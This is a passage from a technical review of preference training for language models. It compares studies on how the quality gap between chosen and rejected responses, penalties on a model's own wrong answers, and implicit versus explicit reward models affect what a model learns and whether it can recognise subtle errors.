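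Two teachers, θ_c and θ_r, label every point, and θ_c is the more accurate. Training pushes a student towards the better teacher's label and away from the worse teacher's. Where the teachers agree, these pushes cancel. Where they disagree, the pushes combine, and on average the student moves in the direction

θ_c − θ_r

with both vectors scaled to length one. The better teacher is closer to θ*, so this difference points partly towards θ* even if both teachers are less accurate than the student. It also contains the teachers' errors. But in a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the teachers' errors rarely reinforce the student's own.

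For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the proof covers at least 90% of possible teacher pairs once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. But the improvement may be tiny. Suppose the student's vector also has length one and all three classifiers' errors are exactly perpendicular to one another. Adding about 8% of the difference between the teachers' vectors to the student's raises its accuracy to 80.2%, the highest possible in that direction. Adding the full difference lowers it to about 71%.

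The student does much better if both teachers make the same errors, because most of those errors cancel in the subtraction. If the teachers err in the same direction, perpendicular to the student's own errors, the student can reach about 87%. This may be a good reason to take both responses from models in the same family, which are likely to share weaknesses.

The proof leaves out two parts of DPO, the reference model and the weight that shrinks as the margin grows. It also predicts that the improvement keeps growing as the gap between the teachers widens, but this did not happen with language models.

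### Where the two studies agree

Geng and colleagues tested how the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers matters. They made 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the larger model's answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and they measured the gap as the difference between the two models' average scores. Benchmark results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55, then levelled off.

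Pan and colleagues found much the same thing. Even the smallest gap in their main comparison, between the best and high answers, was 2.3 points of reward. Their scale can't be converted into GPT-4o's, but the gaps they tested may well have been mostly above the point where the benefit levels off. They interpret their results to mean that making the rejected response worse has limited benefit once the contrast is large enough.

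The studies differ more over the chosen response. Geng and colleagues found that once the chosen answers came from a model about as good as the one being trained, better answers brought little further improvement. Pan and colleagues found that better answers continued to help, but about half of the improvement in their five-benchmark average came from AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues average eleven benchmarks, so the same gain on AlpacaEval 2 would count for less than half as much. Some of Pan and colleagues' low-quality chosen answers may also have been worse than what their model could already write. Geng and colleagues agree that quality matters in that range. When their chosen answers came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was 11.4 points worse than the model being trained, the gain was only 2.1 points.

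Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected answers from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. Training on them caused likelihood displacement, which Geng and colleagues suspect does more harm when both answers are far better than the model's own. An answer from a 32-billion-parameter model is usually a good example for an 8-billion-parameter model, but these pairs trained the smaller model to make such answers less likely.

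### When the worst answer is too bad

A gap can apparently also be too wide. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled hundreds of answers per prompt from the model they were training and scored them with a reward model. They compared the usual practice of choosing the highest-scoring answer and rejecting the lowest with rejecting answers from elsewhere in the score distribution. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 answers per prompt, where the chosen answer was always the highest-scoring one.

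| Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 23.8 |
| Lowest score | 42.0 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
| One standard deviation below the mean | 48.3 |
| Mean score | 48.2 |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 42.3 |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 28.4 |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, an answer two standard deviations below the mean is roughly the ninth worst of 400. Rejecting that answer instead of the worst one improved the result by seven points. The result hardly changed when the rejected answer was anywhere between the mean and two standard deviations below it. Pairs of answers with similar scores gave the worst results, which is consistent with what Geng and colleagues found for small gaps.

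Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor result from the lowest-scoring answers to overfitting, because the pairs with the largest score differences gave the lowest training loss without a matching improvement in the model's answers. To support this, they put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and show that a large difference leaves almost nothing to learn. But DPO's margin starts at zero for every pair, whatever the reward model's scores. Their argument therefore holds only if very low-scoring answers are also easier to separate from the chosen ones, which their loss curves suggest. Another possible explanation is that the lowest of 400 scores often belongs to a broken answer or one the reward model misjudged.

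This is consistent with the good results that Pan and colleagues got from their worst answers, because the worst of five is much less extreme than the worst of 400. Xiao and colleagues' remedy relies on this difference. They reject the lowest-scoring of five randomly drawn answers and choose the best of all the answers. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean. In a normal distribution it would be only about 1.2 below, but their results suggest that rejecting an answer at that level works nearly as well.

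### Pairs that are too hard

The right gap may also depend on the model. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) ranks preference pairs by difficulty, measured by their loss on models that haven't trained on them, and trains only on the easiest ones. Training worked best on the easiest 64% of the data for a model with 3 billion parameters and the easiest 81% for one with 14 billion. According to the paper, this is because the hardest pairs involve distinctions beyond a small model's capacity.

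Mislabelled pairs would also look difficult, since a good model should disagree with them. But a wrong label is wrong for a model of any size, so label errors alone don't readily explain why the larger model could use more of the data. The paper's method, Selective DPO, leaves out the hardest pairs and trains on the rest from easiest to hardest.

A near miss is likely to be difficult for a model that can't yet do the task, although difficulty and similarity aren't the same. The baker's near miss could help a model that usually subtracts correctly but be useless for training one that can't subtract at all. For a weaker model, the clumsy attempt might be the better rejected response.

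### Rejecting a very small model's answers

Developers use the quality gap in current training recipes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly released models, describes 200,000 pairs for training a reasoning model, with chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The developers filtered the chosen responses but not the rejected ones, because they thought mistakes there could provide a useful contrast. Another reason for using just two models was that asking a judge to pick the best answer works well when many different models supply answers, but few reasoning models made their full reasoning available.

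As in Geng and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on the chosen responses made the model worse. It lowered a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. The largest gains from DPO were in mathematics and programming. The model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 58.8 to 66.3, but its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

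The harm from imitation is puzzling because the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, well above the model in training, and because fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers had helped in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Olmo 3's developers suspect that the chosen responses were worse than the examples their model had already learned from. If so, a model's benchmark score is a poor guide to whether other models should be trained to imitate its answers.

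The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, the next stage of training. After that stage, the version trained with DPO averaged 74.1, compared with 71.9 for the version that skipped it, although each figure comes from a single run. These comparisons show that having a rejected response helps, but not that it should come from such a small model. Answers from a 4-billion-parameter model might have worked equally well.

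SmolLM3's developers had applied this kind of preference training to a reasoning model earlier in 2025. *Olmo 3* describes SmolLM3 as an exception at the time, because most work on reasoning models had skipped that stage.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. At first, DPO on these pairs made the model less accurate than it had been after supervised fine-tuning, though the same recipe didn't cause this problem in a conventional model. The developers had configured the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the subnetworks for the larger updates of earlier training stages. When they turned these mechanisms off, DPO made the answers more helpful and preserved the model's reasoning ability. A drop in accuracy after DPO therefore may not mean that the pairs are bad.

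### Weak answers and what the benchmarks measure

None of these experiments tested obvious garbage by itself. The 0.6-billion-parameter model that wrote Olmo 3's rejected responses scores 55.8 on MMLU and 62.3 on IFEval, so it can usually produce a relevant answer. It fails mainly on hard problems, scoring 11.2 on AIME 2024. In the baker's example, its answers would probably be closer to the clumsy attempt than to the word salad. The worst answers in Pan and colleagues' data also came from working language models, and each was the lowest-ranked of five.

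Geng and colleagues' data may still include some garbage. The rejected answers were longer on average than the chosen ones, and the researchers suspect that the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The difference was greatest for the pairs from the models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, where chosen answers averaged 777 tokens and rejected ones 1,318. Those pairs also brought the smallest improvement, but the repetition may not be the cause, because their chosen answers were also the weakest.

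The benchmarks also mainly measure whether a model avoids errors, not whether it can detect them. TruthfulQA comes closest to testing detection. In the version that Pan and colleagues used, the score depends on how much probability the model gives to true answers compared with false ones. With the best chosen responses from UltraFeedback, the score was 62.2 when the rejected responses were the worst available and between 58.6 and 59.4 when they were better. On Open Assistant 2, the quality of the rejected responses made no consistent difference. Even on TruthfulQA, the model never has to identify an answer as wrong, and the false answers are popular misconceptions rather than slips such as 96 − 59 = 47.

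## Does a model learn more from its own mistakes?

Making a mistake less probable changes what a model writes only if the model was likely to make that mistake. In the baker's problem, the model answers "47" about 11% of the time. If training removed that answer and left the others in proportion, "37" would rise from 84% to 95%. Removing "green" would change nothing. A mistake taken from another model could be as likely as "47" or as unlikely as "green", but a model's own mistakes always have some real probability.

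Sampling from the model also limits squeezing. A penalty on log p pushes hard on a token even when the token is already unlikely, but training can penalize the token only when the model writes it. A token with a probability of one in 10,000 is therefore penalized only about once in 10,000 attempts. Averaged over many samples, the penalty on log p behaves like the much gentler penalty on p.

Experiments suggest that a model's own mistakes make good rejected responses, as long as something outside the model, usually a program that checks answers, identifies them as mistakes.

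### Fresh samples and first errors

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues separated the benefit of sampling new responses during training from the benefit of making some responses less likely. They used simple tasks with known ideal answers. In one, the model had to learn to write the shortest possible responses, which it rarely did at first. In another, it had to write responses of the average length in the data, which it already tended to do.

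For short responses, new samples and the downward push both helped, and DPO on new samples worked best. For average-length responses, all the methods did about equally well. The downward push therefore matters most when the model is unlikely to give good responses and has to move away from its usual ones. With ordinary preference data, DPO also improved Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B more than fine-tuning on the chosen responses did. But new samples include good responses as well as bad ones, so these results don't show what the mistakes alone contribute.

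In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2-7B on synthetic mathematics problems with solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then sampled new solutions from the fine-tuned models and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. Training on a model's own correct solutions helped about as much as doubling the number of synthetic problems. Using its wrong solutions as rejected responses in ordinary DPO did not improve on supervised fine-tuning.

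The wrong solutions became useful once Setlur and colleagues located the errors. After each step of a solution, they had the model write several continuations and used them to estimate its chance of still reaching the right answer. In the baker's near miss, this chance stays high after the multiplication and drops to almost zero after "96 − 59 = 47". They cut off each wrong solution at the first step where the chance was lowest, which they call the first pit, and used what remained as the rejected response. This helped about as much as having eight times as many synthetic problems.

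Both versions of DPO used the model's own mistakes, so the gain came from locating the errors. The shortened responses include correct steps before the error but leave out everything that follows from it.

Setlur and colleagues also found that training on correct answers alone can teach a model wrong or irrelevant steps, because a solution can contain such steps and still pass a check of its final answer. When they inserted more of these steps into a model's correct solutions, a model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the model that wrote the originals. Wrong attempts can expose these steps by showing how often they lead to failure.

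### Training on wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones, using 7,500 problems from MATH with eight attempts at each. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

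They compared these with two standard methods that use both kinds of answer. PPO trains a second network to predict rewards, while GRPO compares each answer with others to the same problem. The measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model gets n attempts at a problem and c of them are right, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

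where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. A model that succeeds on 64 of 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of about 90%. A high pass@1 shows that the model is reliable, and a high pass@256 shows that it can find the answer somehow.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and two sets of competition problems.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
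|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

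A model trained only by penalizing its wrong answers scored within a percentage point of the best method on MATH at the first attempt. It also kept the original model's ability to find a correct answer within 256 attempts, which training only on correct answers reduced. AIME has just 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is only two problems.

The results were more striking for Qwen3-4B, which has a mode for reasoning at length before answering. With that mode turned off, Zhu and colleagues found that training on wrong answers raised the model's pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, almost the same as the 94.5% it scores with the mode on. GRPO reached 93.9%, and training on correct answers alone did not improve the score.

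### Where the right answers come from

Zhu and colleagues explain this with the softmax formula. When training penalizes a wrong token, the scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the model shifts towards alternatives that already had a fairly high probability. A token's probability hardly changes if it was already close to 1, which protects grammar and basic facts even when they appear in wrong answers.

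Suppose the model gives "47" a probability of 0.84, "37" 0.11 and "27" 0.04. A small training step that makes "47" less likely raises the probability of "37" about four times as much as that of "27". If "27" had been the second choice, it would have gained the most, but the checker would have rejected it too as the model wrote it more often. Training works by elimination, and it reaches the right answer only if the model already gives that answer some probability.

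The result is less surprising than the title suggests, because the two halves of the training have the same goal. Training on correct answers maximizes the chance of being right, and training on wrong answers minimizes the chance of being wrong. These chances add up to one, so

−∇P(wrong) = ∇P(right)

With unlimited samples and tiny steps, rewarding correct attempts and penalizing wrong ones would change the model in the same way. In practice, each update uses only a few attempts, so the effects can differ. Suppose a solution can begin equally well with A or B, each with a probability of 0.45, or badly with C, with a probability of 0.10. With a step size of 1, rewarding an attempt that began with A changes the scores of A, B and C by +0.55, −0.45 and −0.10. B becomes less likely although it is just as good as A. Penalizing an attempt that began with C changes the scores by +0.45, +0.45 and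 −0.90, so A and B remain equally likely. Training on wrong answers can therefore preserve variety even when they contain no information that the correct answers lack.

Training on wrong answers doesn't completely preserve variety. *Beyond the Sampled Token* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in the same way and tracked their most likely next tokens. Probability still concentrated on the top choice, but more slowly. To avoid squeezing, the paper's method strengthens the penalty only when the wrong token is the top choice. It also spreads the reward for a correct token over several likely alternatives. The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 by 17.6 points and its pass@256 by 4.1, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

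A model trained on its own wrong answers relies on a checker to identify them, and it may not learn what makes them bad. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the training seems to have mostly changed how often the model uses abilities it already had. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved no larger a share of MATH than the original, and the trained Qwen3-4B only matched what the original could already do in its other mode. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the training refines existing knowledge.

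The test problems were new, so the model must have learned to avoid some general kinds of mistake, not just particular wrong answers. The original model already scored 96.9% on MATH, which left little room to show any new ability. Pass@k doesn't measure whether the model would recognize those mistakes in someone else's solution.

Another limit is that Zhu and colleagues used only Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics. Performance also declined after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone. Adding the correct answers at a tenth of the weight prevented this, so long training runs may need some updates that make correct answers more likely.

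### When the penalty reaches correct answers

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Training makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With rewards of 1 and 0 and six right answers out of eight, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. With only one right answer out of eight, the right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. GRPO therefore penalizes a mistake most heavily on problems that the model usually solves.

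Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that these penalties can make the right answers in the same group less likely, or only slightly more likely, an effect they call lazy likelihood displacement. They made a single GRPO update on one problem at a time and measured how much the log-likelihood of the right answers changed. For a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, the log-likelihood fell on a significant portion of the problems. In the models they tested, many of the worst-affected problems improved several times as much without the penalties.

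Deng and colleagues inspected the worst-affected problems and found that the penalized answers were nearly correct or were correct but in the wrong format. In one problem, which asks for the number of odd primes below 30, the wrong answer's reasoning is sound until it leaves out 29 and counts eight instead of nine. To find the tokens responsible, they use a score that, like CHES, compares hidden embeddings. The score identifies words such as "odd" and "prime", which correct answers also need, and their method reduces the penalty on those words.

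Removing all penalties made the model worse. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1 over five benchmarks with GRPO, 39.8 with no penalties and 41.9 with selective penalties. The largest improvement over GRPO was 2.4 points, for Qwen2.5-3B, which is about how much five more correct answers on one 40-question benchmark would raise the average. The evidence that penalties can hold back right answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that this method makes models much better.

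Displacement can do more damage in long tasks. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine. The likelihood of right answers fell while the rewards were still rising. After about 120 steps, that likelihood dropped sharply, the updates became very large and training collapsed.

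By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as the search in a right answer. GRPO penalized these good searches along with the mistakes that followed. As the searches became less likely, each penalty had a greater effect, and the model eventually began writing random tokens.

The proposed fix adds a term to the loss that opposes drops in likelihood, but only for the tokens that cause them. It prevented the collapse and, compared with plain GRPO, raised average scores on seven benchmarks by 45% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for the 7-billion-parameter one. These gains are large partly because plain GRPO did so badly.

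Wrong solutions can contain enough sound reasoning for a model to benefit from imitating them. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Tian et al., 2026) found that training directly on wrong reasoning can improve performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

### When nobody picks out the mistakes

Pan and colleagues describe a form of DPO in which the model's own responses teach it almost nothing. The chosen responses are good and stay the same throughout training, while each rejected response is a new sample from the model, whatever its quality. When β is small, every pair has a weight of about one half, so the average push on the rejected responses is proportional to

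Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

Lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others. Because the model samples each response in proportion to its probability, these changes cancel when averaged over every possible response. This leaves the pull towards the chosen responses, which is supervised fine-tuning, and a weaker term that keeps the model close to the reference model.

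To test this, Pan and colleagues compared the method with supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses:

| Chosen responses from | Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Supervised fine-tuning | 35.8 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO with new rejected responses | 37.6 | 62.4 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Supervised fine-tuning | 18.7 | 55.2 |
| Open Assistant 2 | DPO with new rejected responses | 19.0 | 55.5 |

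The results are close, as the theorem predicts, though DPO did slightly better on nine of the ten individual scores. The approximation is least accurate when the margins grow large enough to move the weights away from one half, which may explain some of the difference.

This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' results. Their checker removes the right answers from the sum before training lowers the probability of any answer. The remaining terms add up to ∇P(wrong), which isn't zero, so training against them makes the model more likely to be right. Without that selection, training lowers the probability of good and bad answers alike, and nothing in the rejected responses distinguishes the two.

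Pan and colleagues' other results also suggest that selection matters. With the same chosen responses from UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO that rejected the worst of five existing answers scored about two points higher on average than DPO that rejected unselected samples from the model. In another experiment, they selected rejected responses from the model itself using rejection sampling, which picks from several samples by score. Replacing 10% of the data with pairs containing these responses raised AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, but lowered TruthfulQA from 58.6 to 56.7. With worse chosen responses, AlpacaEval 2 rose by only 1.9 points.

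### Restraining or steering

Most training pushes some responses up and others down at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what each push contributes. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* separates them. Wang and colleagues let training finish, then have the final model answer prompts that they kept out of training. They call these answers endpoints. Going back to earlier checkpoints, they calculate whether the downward push was moving the model towards the endpoints or away from them:

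δ = ∇L_end · ∇L⁻

L_end is the average of −log π over the endpoint answers, and L⁻ is the part of the training loss that pushes responses down. If δ is positive, a small step on L⁻ makes the endpoint answers more likely. The same calculation gives a score for the upward push, and because gradients add, the two scores sum to the score for the whole loss. The scores closely matched the changes that Wang and colleagues measured after real training steps.

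| Training | Test prompts | Upward push | Downward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, which only pushes down | Forgetting task | – | Towards endpoints |
| DPO | Similar to training prompts | Towards | No clear direction |
| DPO | From a different dataset | Towards, later away | Away, later towards |
| PPO | From a different dataset | Towards | Away |
| GRPO | New tool-use tasks | Towards | Away |

Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains a model to forget particular answers. Its result agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that training a model only to make certain responses less likely can change it in a consistent direction.

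The DPO results come from Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, trained on UltraFeedback. On prompts from Anthropic-HH, the downward push at first restrained the upward push, and later the upward push restrained the downward one. Each seems useful as a restraint, since removing the downward push early in training or the upward push late in training lowered the model's win rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later steering helps DPO generalize to unfamiliar prompts. This is plausible, but the endpoints are the final model's own responses, which aren't known to be good.

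Gradually shifting the weight from the upward push to the downward one during DPO raised win rates in all the models tested. This supports the idea that the two pushes matter at different times, although the timing of the shift requires some tuning.

In PPO and GRPO, the downward push consistently opposed the upward one and never moved the model steadily towards the endpoints. Wang and colleagues interpret this as encouraging exploration, since it keeps the model from settling too early on the answers it currently favours. Shared wording might also explain part of the opposition. If the final model solves the baker's problem correctly, its solution probably contains "12 trays of 8 rolls make 96 rolls". Penalizing a near miss that contains the same sentence makes that solution less likely, and so lowers δ, even if it also makes the subtraction error rarer.

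### What would reconcile the results

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what training combines with the penalty on rejected responses. When training only penalizes mistakes, the probabilities the model already assigns to other responses determine what replaces them. When it also rewards good answers, those answers mostly determine how the model changes, and the penalties can restrain the model, correct it or interfere with its learning. Pan and colleagues' theorem covers the special case in which the rejected responses aren't selected for being wrong.

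Endpoint probing could test this more directly if it used right and wrong answers as separate endpoints. If GRPO's penalties moved the model away from wrong endpoints much faster than from right ones, they would be removing errors, even though their score for all endpoints together was negative. If they moved it away from both at the same rate, exploration or shared wording would be a better explanation.

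A different experiment could show whether it matters that the mistakes are the model's own. Researchers could train one copy of a model on its own checked mistakes and another copy on a different model's checked mistakes, matching the two sets by how likely the original model was to write them. Both copies would get the same problems, chosen responses and amount of training. If the other model's mistakes worked equally well, that likelihood would explain the benefit, and developers could collect rejected responses from any model that tends to make similar errors.

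## Can a model trained this way recognise subtle failures?

Preference training can make a model write fewer bad responses, at least of the kinds it trained on. It is less clear whether it also helps the model tell a good response from a subtly bad one, because different ways of measuring this don't always give the same result. Researchers can compare the probabilities a model gives to two responses, compute its implicit rewards, ask for its verdict or examine its internal activity. The most convincing successes come from models trained specifically to criticize. DPO can also produce a good judge, but its judgments often depend heavily on wording.

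### Ranking by probability

The simplest test is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that most preference-trained models scored below 60% on common datasets. On one of these, UltraFeedback, such a score is better than it looks, because the models had to put four responses in exactly the right order, which guessing would achieve only about 4% of the time.

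The next table covers AlpacaFarm, a dataset of pairs that several people rated. The last column gives an estimate of what perfect training would achieve, taken as the median over a range of β values.

| Model | Accuracy by total probability | Accuracy by average per token | Perfect training, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 54% | 73% |
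| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 53% | 97% |

Length explains some of the low scores in the first column. Chosen responses are usually longer, and every extra token lowers a response's total probability. But even with per-token averaging, all four models score far below what perfect training would give.

To see why, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2-7B on Anthropic-HH and tracked individual pairs. They measured the results at the point where the loss on held-out data was lowest, where a developer would normally stop training. By then, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that Pythia-2.8B had ranked wrongly at the start. The loss had fallen mainly because the model widened the gap between the two responses in pairs it already ranked correctly.

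Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-likelihood that is higher than the chosen one's by c. DPO must widen the gap by c before the ranking flips. By that point, the loss on the pair has fallen to

log(1 + e^(−βc))

The table shows what this means with β at 0.1, where every pair starts with a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5.

| Head start of the rejected response (c) | Loss when the ranking flips | DPO weight at that point |
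|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair with a head start of 50 contributes almost nothing to training by the time its ranking changes. Head starts that large arise easily when two long answers differ in wording throughout, and Chen and colleagues found that the pairs that were hard for DPO were much longer than the easy ones.

DPO is better suited to near misses. If a model gives "47" a probability of 0.84 and "37" a probability of 0.11, the head start is only about 2, so training reverses the ranking while the pair still has nearly its full weight. The formula suggests that DPO should correct rankings most easily in closely matched pairs, although displacement may lower the probability of both responses in the process.

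Ranking accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model recognises subtle failures. A correct solution in unusual wording can easily be less probable than a near miss in ordinary wording, even if the model can tell which is right. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy because many preference-training methods are designed to improve it, but they don't recommend it as a measure of a model's quality. In their Pythia-2.8B run, ranking accuracy and the quality of the model's own answers rose together at first. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers less often. Training a model until it gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability could well make its own answers worse.

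### The implicit reward on new responses

The implicit reward is a fairer test because it subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood, which removes the advantage of responses that were already likely under that model. Researchers usually compare it with an explicit reward model, a separate network like the one in InstructGPT, trained on the same pairs. The explicit model computes its score from the hidden state at the end of the response instead of from token probabilities.

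In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of judge from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. Each judge learned from one preference dataset, then ranked new pairs from that dataset and five others. On the dataset used for training, the explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, so the two were about equal. On the other datasets it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, but its advantage in accuracy averaged only 3% and was at most 7%.

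The choice of judge affected later training. Lin and colleagues had each judge label new answers from Gemma-2B, then trained the model on those labels. After two rounds, the model trained with the explicit judge beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time on AlpacaEval, compared with 11.1% for the model trained with the implicit judge. Both started at 10.1%.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced the gap to wording. They trained both kinds of judge to prefer four handwritten responses that agreed with a statement to four that disagreed with it, then tested them on paraphrases. Both kinds scored 100% on the original responses, and the explicit judges also scored 100% on the paraphrases. The implicit judges scored about 2% on the paraphrases, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned to prefer the wrong ones.

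The difference comes from how one training step affects a response that isn't in the data. Let h be the hidden state at the end of the new response, and h⁺ and h⁻ the hidden states at the end of the chosen and rejected ones. If training changes only the explicit model's final layer, the new response's score changes in proportion to

h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

Hidden states tend to capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should have a similar hidden state, and training that raises the chosen response's score should raise the paraphrase's too. The implicit reward also depends on the specific tokens, whose probabilities must sum to one at each position. Making "37" more likely after "96 − 59 =" can therefore make "thirty-seven" less likely, although the two mean the same.

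Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-token responses when the hidden states stay fixed. Training a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" raises the score of "Yes", lowers the score of "No" and leaves all other scores unchanged. The model therefore learns nothing about whether "Sure" is better than "Never", and its accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50% however long it trains.

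Real training also changes the hidden states, so Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison with ordinary data and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
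| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit judges trained on mathematics scored nearly perfectly on held-out data but did little better than guessing on mathematics from another source, so the high score did not show that they could recognize errors in general. Yet after training on chat, the implicit judges scored ten points higher than the explicit ones on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this open. The chat result limits Lin and colleagues' conclusion, since their tests covered general preferences and summaries but not code or reasoning.

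### Judging what the model can't write

Razin and colleagues show that a DPO-trained model can learn to judge responses without learning to write good ones. This undercuts one explanation for the implicit reward's weaknesses, which was that the model has to learn both. They prove that an implicit reward can place every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a model that originally wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts would now do so at most about once in 45 million.

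They also demonstrated this with Pythia-1B. Each prompt described a network of points, and a correct response was a route that visited every point once and returned to the start. The rejected responses listed the same points in an order that didn't form such a route, so the model couldn't identify them by their vocabulary. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the correct route 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than an explicit reward model did, even though Pythia-1B never wrote a correct route.

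In this case, the model detects a fairly subtle failure but doesn't avoid making it. The result came from training on hard negatives in a narrow task, and the test pairs were made in the same way as the training pairs. An outside program also has to compute the implicit reward, so the result doesn't show how the model would answer if asked whether a route is correct.

Training a model directly to judge whether a response is good may give better results. Razin and colleagues also studied reward models that read a response and are scored on the probability they give to "Yes" when asked whether it is good. Their main conclusions about explicit reward models held for these too. The advantage over implicit rewards therefore doesn't require a special output layer. A language model can learn to judge through its ordinary output if training puts the response in the prompt.

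### Small errors and attractive formatting

Explicit reward models also struggle with small errors. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for detecting such errors, includes a sentence about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model scored the correct sentence 4.48 and a copy with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66.

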